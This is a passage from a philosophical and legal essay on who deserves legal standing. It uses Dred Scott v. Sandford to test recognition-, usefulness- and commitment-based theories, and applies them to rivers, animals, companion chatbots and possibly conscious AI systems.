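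Supporters also expect the new entity to help protect its owners from liability for what the agents do. This is hard to reconcile with the promise of accountability, since Zucca's worry about thinly funded AI entities would apply to AICs too.

Nay argued in 2023 that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company. If he is right, a ban on AI personhood may achieve less than its sponsors hope, because an AI system could act through an ordinary company that the ban doesn't cover. Liebman cites an article in which Linda Halsey urges Idaho to repeal the AI part of its statute because that part conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI systems run. If a Delaware AIC did business in Idaho, the state's courts might have to decide whether it was a company, which can be a person there, or an artificial intelligence, which cannot.

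### Protection without personhood

The public does not necessarily agree with legislators about what should have legal standing. At the first hearing on Utah's bill, six residents spoke against it. One of them, a master's student, presented a survey of Utahns in which 60% somewhat or strongly supported a "rights of nature" approach to protecting the shrinking Great Salt Lake. The committee still approved the bill by a large majority.

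The question was about a way of protecting the lake, and someone could say yes because she wants the lake to survive, so the answers don't show that most Utahns think it is a person. Nan Seymour, who campaigns for the lake, told the committee that rights of nature were a proven route to restoration, and also that the lake was sacred and had an inherent right to flourish. Supporters who accept only the first reason might be just as happy with a strict law on water use.

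Some opponents of personhood are also willing to grant protection. Kennedy, the senator who asked about the cow's driving licence, said the legislature could give the lake a right to "be functional" without giving it a person's rights. New York's majority took much the same position on animals. DiFiore called them sentient beings, not mere things, and listed the state's laws against cruelty and neglect, its restrictions on using elephants for entertainment, and its rules for trusts that pay for a pet's care.

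Relationships matter in some of these laws. When a couple in New York divorces, a judge may consider the best interests of their companion animal in deciding who keeps it. Hens on commercial farms get no such consideration, and people's ties to their pets explain this difference better than any fact about the animals' minds. None of the theories alone describes all three parts of New York's approach: an animal's capacity to suffer helps explain its protection from cruelty, its place in a household can bring it further consideration, and its species keeps it from being a legal person.

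The survey by de Graaf and colleagues suggests that public support for robot rights depends mainly on whether people perceive robots as having minds. Judges and legislators have mostly given other reasons. If more people come to believe that the AI systems they talk to are conscious, laws like the one proposed in Ohio may become harder to defend politically, whether or not those people are right.

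## Whether these views can say that a refusal of standing is wrong

The judges who rejected the elephants' cases relied partly on the fact that the law had never recognised an animal as a person. The US Supreme Court gave a similar reason in 1857 when it ruled in Dred Scott v. Sandford that Scott, an enslaved man, could not sue in federal court.

Dred Scott was a slave in Missouri. A former owner, an army doctor named Emerson, had kept him for some years in Illinois and at Fort Snelling, where slavery was illegal. For nearly thirty years Missouri's courts had freed people in his position, but in 1852 the state's highest court refused to free him. Scott then sued in federal court, naming John Sandford, who now claimed to own him and his family. That court could hear the case only if the two men were citizens of different states. Sandford was a citizen of New York, so Scott had to be a citizen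 of Missouri.

In *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, Chief Justice Roger Taney held that Scott was not a citizen. He wrote that black Americans, free or enslaved, were not among the people who had made the Constitution. According to Taney, white Americans of that time had thought that black people had "no rights which the white man was bound to respect", and they therefore had only those rights that the people in power "might choose to grant them". He said it was not the court's job to decide whether this was just.

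His opinion rests largely on recognition. He treats political standing as membership in a community, and decides who belongs by asking whom the founding members accepted. He does say that the founders considered black people an inferior class of beings, but he presents this mainly as a report of their belief.

### The objection

Almost everyone now thinks that slavery wronged the people it enslaved, and that refusing them standing was part of the wrong. The objection is that someone who bases standing on recognition, usefulness or commitment cannot explain why that refusal was wrong.

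1. Refusing standing to enslaved people wronged them.
2. It would still have wronged them if nobody in power had recognised them, if everyone in power had gained by excluding them, and if nobody had ever made a commitment to include them.
3. If standing rests only on recognition, usefulness or commitment, people in that situation have no claim to it.
4. Refusing people something to which they have no claim does not wrong them.
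5. So standing does not rest only on recognition, usefulness or commitment.

The second premise matters most, because the actual history was less bleak than the situation it describes. According to that premise, the wrong did not depend on the ways in which the actual history was better. Arendt seems to rely on the same thought when she warns that a majority could vote to kill some of its members. The Fourteenth Amendment overturned Taney's ruling on citizenship in 1868. If standing is nothing more than recognition, black Americans acquired a claim to citizenship that year. Most people would say instead that the country finally admitted a claim they already had.

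The usefulness of granting standing is an especially poor explanation of why refusing it is wrong. Connecticut banned the import of slaves in 1774 on the ground that their increasing number was "injurious to the poor, and inconvenient". Taney quoted this to show that the legislators had acted for the benefit of white people. Douglass, in *The Dred Scott Decision*, a speech he gave two months after the ruling, admitted that a recent turn against slavery in St Louis was "purely a white man's victory". He welcomed it but said he would much prefer a judgment against slavery based on both "white" and "black" reasons. A law that frees slaves because slavery is no longer profitable does end the injustice, but if that is the only reason for the law, the slaves had no complaint while slavery was profitable.

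Pragmatists may reject the second premise, because they do not think there are facts about standing beyond what communities decide. Leibo and colleagues treat the idea of dignity as a social tool. People have learned from painful experience that it is easy to justify making a group suffer once its members are described as "mere means", so they appeal to dignity to cut such arguments short. This explains well why the word is useful. But the experience was painful because of what happened to the victims, which was just as bad for them whether or not their oppressors learned from it.

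Other defenders accept the second premise and deny the third. They look for something besides inner nature that could give excluded people a claim.

### Making the claim oneself

One possible basis for calling a refusal of standing wrong is the demand that excluded people make for themselves. On Rancière's view, people gain rights by acting as if they already had them, and Scott did this when he sued. Douglass made a related point in the 1852 speech that Phillips takes as her model, which is excerpted in *Rights and Slavery*. He said that Black Americans took part in every kind of human enterprise, and yet "we are called upon to prove that we are men". The law also treated slaves as able to understand it whenever it held them responsible. Leibo and colleagues mention that legal systems treated escaped slaves as quasi-persons when assigning responsibility. Justice John McLean, who dissented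 in Scott's case, wrote that a slave is "amenable to the laws of God and man".

This reply requires only a functional capacity, the ability to understand a rule and make a demand under it. It does not require consciousness or any other intrinsic moral property. But Sandford also claimed to own Scott and his family, and the court upheld his claim. To say that Scott's claim was better, we need a reason other than the fact that Scott made it.

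Making a claim also cannot explain what was wrong with enslaving a newborn, who cannot make one. One person can make a claim for another, as Scott did when he sued on behalf of his wife, Harriet, and their two daughters as well as himself. But the claim must then rest on something about the person it is for. Douglass had more reason than most to value protest, but he did not think that protest created the right to liberty. He said of a man's right to liberty that "It was his before he comprehended it."

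### The nation's own principles

The Declaration of Independence says that all men are created equal, so critics could accuse the United States of violating its own principles. Taney conceded that these words "would seem to embrace the whole human family". But he argued that if the founders had meant to include black people, their conduct would have been "utterly and flagrantly inconsistent" with what they said. Since he took the founders to be honourable men who understood their own language, he concluded that they could not have meant to include black people.

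The argument shows that an appeal to consistency achieves little by itself, because a community whose conduct conflicts with its principles can read the principles more narrowly instead of changing its conduct. Justice Benjamin Curtis, the other dissenter, rejected Taney's reading. He thought the founders had asserted universal truths and were ready to act on them as far as circumstances allowed.

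Curtis also showed that Taney's history was wrong. When the states ratified the Articles of Confederation, free descendants of African slaves were citizens in at least five of them. Those who met the usual conditions could vote, so some had probably voted on the adoption of the Constitution. In 1778 South Carolina's delegates had asked Congress to limit the privileges of citizenship to white people, but eight states opposed the change, two supported it and one was divided. Lincoln relied on Curtis in his June 1857 *Speech on the Dred Scott Decision* when he said that the ruling rested partly on "assumed historical facts which were not really true".

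This evidence refutes Taney even if standing is only recognition, because the founding generation had recognised some black citizens. But it doesn't support a claim to standing for the people who were still slaves, because no state recognised them as citizens.

The appeal to stated principles does not need an intrinsic moral property, although the excluded people must fit the description in those principles. Its weakness is that it depends on what the community happens to have said, so a slave society whose founding document promised equality only to white men could be consistent. The appeal works well in politics because people don't have to accept any new principles. Douglass used it when he called the Constitution and the Declaration a platform broad enough for the freedom of everyone, whatever their colour. In the same speech he said that Taney could not "change the essential nature of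 things", so he evidently did not think that the wrong consisted in hypocrisy.

### Justifying the use of force

Another reply is that a state owes a justification to everyone against whom it uses force. Abizadeh's argument about border guards has this form, and Benhabib's account of communicative freedom is close to it. Taney wrote that the colonists had governed their slaves "with absolute and despotic power". On this view, the use of that power gave the slaves a claim to a justification that their masters could not have provided. This reply is better than an appeal to the nation's principles because the claim does not depend on whether the masters recognised it or had ever professed to believe in equality.

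But people also use force on horses and rocks. Douglass complained that the ruling made slaves property in the same sense as "horses, sheep, and swine", which assumes that slaves differ from these animals. A supporter of this reply therefore has to say which things subject to force are owed reasons.

She might say that we owe reasons to those who can understand and reject them. Scott plainly had this functional capacity, but requiring it leaves out newborns, as Benhabib's theory does. A deeper difficulty is that if she says everyone with this capacity is owed a justification for their own sake, she is treating the capacity as an intrinsic moral property. She can test for it without asking about consciousness, but it now grounds standing in her theory as consciousness does in others.

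Alternatively, she might say that we owe a justification to anyone whom force can hurt, with a guardian or representative hearing it for those who cannot. This covers the newborn, but it explicitly relies on sentience.

### Living at another's mercy

A person is dominated, in the sense used here, if someone else has unchecked power over her, whether or not he uses it. This explains why slavery wrongs people even if their master is kind. The laws against cruel masters that defenders of slavery liked to mention did not end this domination, because slaves had no say in those laws and the people who granted the protection could take it away. Taney's phrase about rights that those in power "might choose to grant" fairly describes domination, though he did not mean it as a criticism.

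Curtis came close to this argument when he warned that Congress could create an oligarchy if it could decide which native-born people were citizens. But he accepted that each state could decide who its own citizens were, so he was objecting to Congress having that power rather than to the power itself.

Although domination is a relationship, this reply still needs an inner property in whoever is dominated. A sculptor has unchecked power over a block of clay, and nobody objects, because nothing can go badly for the clay. A functional capacity, such as pursuing goals, is not enough to make such power wrong. The sole owner of a solvent company can wind it up whenever he likes, and so end its goals, but he does not wrong the company by having this power. Scott was different because he had a life of his own that his owner could ruin.

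This seems to be the best of the four replies, because it identifies what is distinctive about slavery. It also depends most clearly on an intrinsic moral property. The property can be modest, since the victim only has to be someone for whom things can go well or badly, even if she is not rational or able to speak.

### Slaveholders and inner nature

Phillips and others counter that people have used claims about inner nature to exclude others at least as often as to include them. A good example is *The Dred Scott Decision*, an edition of Taney's opinion published in New York in 1860. J. H. Van Evrie, a doctor and one of the publishers, wrote the introduction, and an appendix covered the "natural history" of what its title called the prognathous race.

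Taney had reported what the founders believed about black people, but Van Evrie thought the belief was true. He wrote that slavery suited the black man's "essential nature", and that American laws had regulated slavery without establishing it, so only local law could make black people free. McLean, by contrast, had argued in his dissent that property in a human being "does not arise from nature" and exists only where local law creates it. Van Evrie and Douglass used nearly the same phrase about essential nature to support opposite conclusions.

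Van Evrie's argument has the form that the properties view requires. He names a property, claims that one group has it and another lacks it, and concludes that the two should have different standing. A defender of the properties view can answer that his claims were false, and that the differences he alleged would not have justified slavery even if they were real. Someone who reasons less well than her neighbour can still suffer, love her children and want to run her own life. A critic who never appeals to what people are like cannot make either point against him.

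The same edition shows that appeals to recognition are no safer. Taney excluded black people by citing what white people had believed and practised, Van Evrie excluded them by citing biology, and both got their facts wrong. Correcting Taney's facts would have restored standing only to people whom some state had already accepted, whereas correcting Van Evrie's would have removed his case for enslaving anyone.

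Phillips's worry about tests does not change this, because the reason for granting a status can differ from what officials check. A law can protect every human being without testing anyone, and the reason for the law can still be that human beings have lives that others can ruin.

### Manufactured recognition

If recognition is enough for standing, a community can also go wrong by granting standing it should refuse. The memory of slavery makes people uneasy about refusing anything that seems to ask for rights. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum felt in the early 1990s that rejecting AI personhood resembled slave owners refusing rights to people because they were not white. He eventually rejected the comparison, but a company could exploit the unease behind it.

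Leibo and colleagues use the term "dark patterns" for designs that exploit psychological biases to get people to act against their own interests. They describe how a designer could make users treat a companion chatbot as a person by giving it a stable personality, an expressive voice, and a memory for birthdays and relatives' names. The designer might also give it apparent weaknesses, such as needing to "rest", because these arouse the feelings that lead people to protect children. They cite a two-month study in which robots that remembered past meetings held children's interest better. Developers have commercial reasons to do this, and loneliness makes some users especially vulnerable.

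Attachment can then lead to political demands. On the forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, many members say they are in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Each "partner" consists of a long record of conversations and the particular model that continues them. If the developer retires that model, a new one may produce a very different character from the same record, and users can experience this as a death. Leibo and colleagues think such users have strong motives to seek laws that would keep old models running, and could easily present those laws as protecting the AI's welfare.

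Suppose a company sells the same model in two forms, as a companion with a name and a voice and as a plain assistant for office work. If recognition is enough for standing, the companion could acquire standing while the assistant has none, only because of how the products were designed. The company could also take that standing away by releasing an update that made the companion so dull that users lost interest. A company that had built a conscious system and wanted to treat it however it liked could keep it from gaining standing by making it dull from the start.

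Leibo and colleagues have trouble saying that manufactured recognition is mistaken, because they think an entity becomes a person when a community treats it as one, but they can say that such recognition is harmful. They advise regulators to aim to reduce conflict between people and to disregard the supposed feelings of artefacts. If people's attachments force a compromise that protects an AI system, they want the compromise to include limits on manipulation.

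This is sensible advice about systems that feel nothing, since only people can then be hurt, but it would have been terrible advice about slaves. When Missouri's highest court refused to free Scott in 1852, its judges were also trying to avoid conflict. They said that "times are not as they were" because of a growing hostility to slavery, which they expected to destroy the government and did not want to encourage. Leibo and colleagues are not writing about human beings and would surely reject the comparison, but the obvious reason to reject it is that Scott could suffer and a mere artefact cannot.

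Lisa Siraganian, who wrote *Tool or Colleague?*, has a different objection. She starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Someone playing against a chess computer does well to treat it as if it wanted to win, because this helps her predict its moves. Siraganian argues that writers on AI personhood slide from this useful pretence to the claim that machines really have intentions, and from there to a claim about how we must treat them. Ordinary verbs such as "ask" and "recognise" make the slide easier. (Dennett himself came to think that companies that make "counterfeit digital people" should face harsh penalties.)

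Siraganian's example is Ai-Da, a robot that its promoters present as an artist. They have dressed it in smocks and photographed it among its pictures in what looks like a Victorian studio, and they call some of the pictures self-portraits. She complains that commentators accept this description without asking whether the robot has any awareness or intention. This is a good objection, but it appeals to properties, because we cannot call recognition counterfeit without some idea of what the recognised thing would have to be like for the recognition to be genuine.

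Siraganian (2026), in *Two Problems with Personhood*, adds that newer candidates for personhood have rights without duties, because they cannot grasp that they ought to do anything. She thinks the idea of a person has to become very thin to cover them all. According to Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026), in the first weeks of 2026 a New Zealand bill proposed making whales legal persons, a coalition of tribes declared the Colorado River a legal person, and Puerto Rico granted legal personality to zygotes. But infants also have rights without duties. Her remarks about how often Siri fails are even weaker, since an extremely capable system could feel nothing, and one that constantly makes mistakes could suffer.

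She quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley's remark that we cannot treat something "as both a tool and a colleague". Slaveholders did treat people as both. They owned them as property, but also trusted them to manage businesses and punished them for breaking the law. Midgley's remark is more plausible as a claim about what we can justify. If something is a colleague, we may not use it merely as a tool, and we cannot tell which it is from how we already treat it.

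### Five cases compared

The table shows what each position gives us reason to do, which may differ from current law. It assumes that sentience is the relevant property for the properties view, and it uses Phillips's version of the view that equality is a commitment.

| Case | Properties view | Right to have rights | Creation of law | Usefulness | Relationship | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
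| Stateless infant | Yes | Yes | As enacted | Only for others' sake | If someone responds to her | Yes |
| Adult with severe cognitive disability | Yes | Yes, as a human being | As enacted | Only for others' sake | If someone responds to her | Yes |
| River | Only for others' sake | No | As enacted | If it helps people | Yes, for those who live with it | No |
| Non-conscious AI agent that trades | Only for others' sake | Unclear | As enacted | Yes, to property and contracts | If people respond to it as someone | No |
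| Conscious AI system nobody recognises | Yes | Unclear | As enacted | Only if it can trade or fight | No | No |

The column for the creation of law has the same entry in every row because Kelsen and Dewey explain what a legal person is, not who ought to be one.

Like the refugees of the 1930s, the stateless infant has nothing to sell and threatens nobody, so arguments from usefulness justify giving her standing only if other people benefit from it. Relational theorists can justify her standing if someone takes her in. If nobody does, they need something like Metz's view, on which her capacity for relationships is enough. Those who accept a right to have rights say that she must belong somewhere, though the right alone does not settle where.

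In the disabled adult's case, the sharpest disagreement is among defenders of the properties view. If standing requires rationality, hers depends on arguments about potential or human nature, but if it requires sentience, she qualifies as easily as anyone. Arendt's emphasis on actions and opinions is also hard to apply to this woman, although Arendt meant the right for every human being. Phillips's commitment provides the most direct answer because it includes the woman regardless of her abilities. Leibo and colleagues observe that modern societies give people a larger bundle of rights and responsibilities as they grow up. It may be reasonable for this woman to continue to have few responsibilities, but not for her to have few protections.

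In the Māori account that Leibo and colleagues describe, the Whanganui River is an ancestor that has shaped the lives of the local people, who owe it care in return. This gives them a strong reason to act as its guardians, but it is less clear what reason it gives a distant power company that wants the water. The company may owe it to the tribe to respect the relationship, but that is a duty to people. The company owes something to the river itself only if the river has interests or if outsiders can be bound by a relationship they have no part in.

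The properties view and the appeal to usefulness lead to nearly opposite conclusions about the two AI cases. The trading agent can keep agreements and pay damages, so there may be good reasons to let it hold property. But if it feels nothing, a legislature that later abolished its rights would wrong only the people who had relied on them. Arendt's successors have no settled view of either system, because it is unclear whether a machine could answer for itself as a member of a community.

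The unrecognised conscious system is in the situation that the objection's second premise describes. Nobody accepts it, nobody has made a commitment to it, and its owner profits from its exclusion. If enslaved people would have been wronged in that situation, it is hard to see why the system would not be, unless being human matters in itself. Phillips does not explain why it would. If nobody recognises the system because nobody can tell that it is conscious, the community faces Schwitzgebel's dilemma and may not be to blame for its mistake, but the system would still suffer for it.

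A legislature could treat both systems properly if it distinguished standing granted for people's convenience from standing owed to the holder. If it recognized AI persons only on the basis of trade, it would give rights to the agent that would lose nothing without them and might leave the conscious system as its owner's property.
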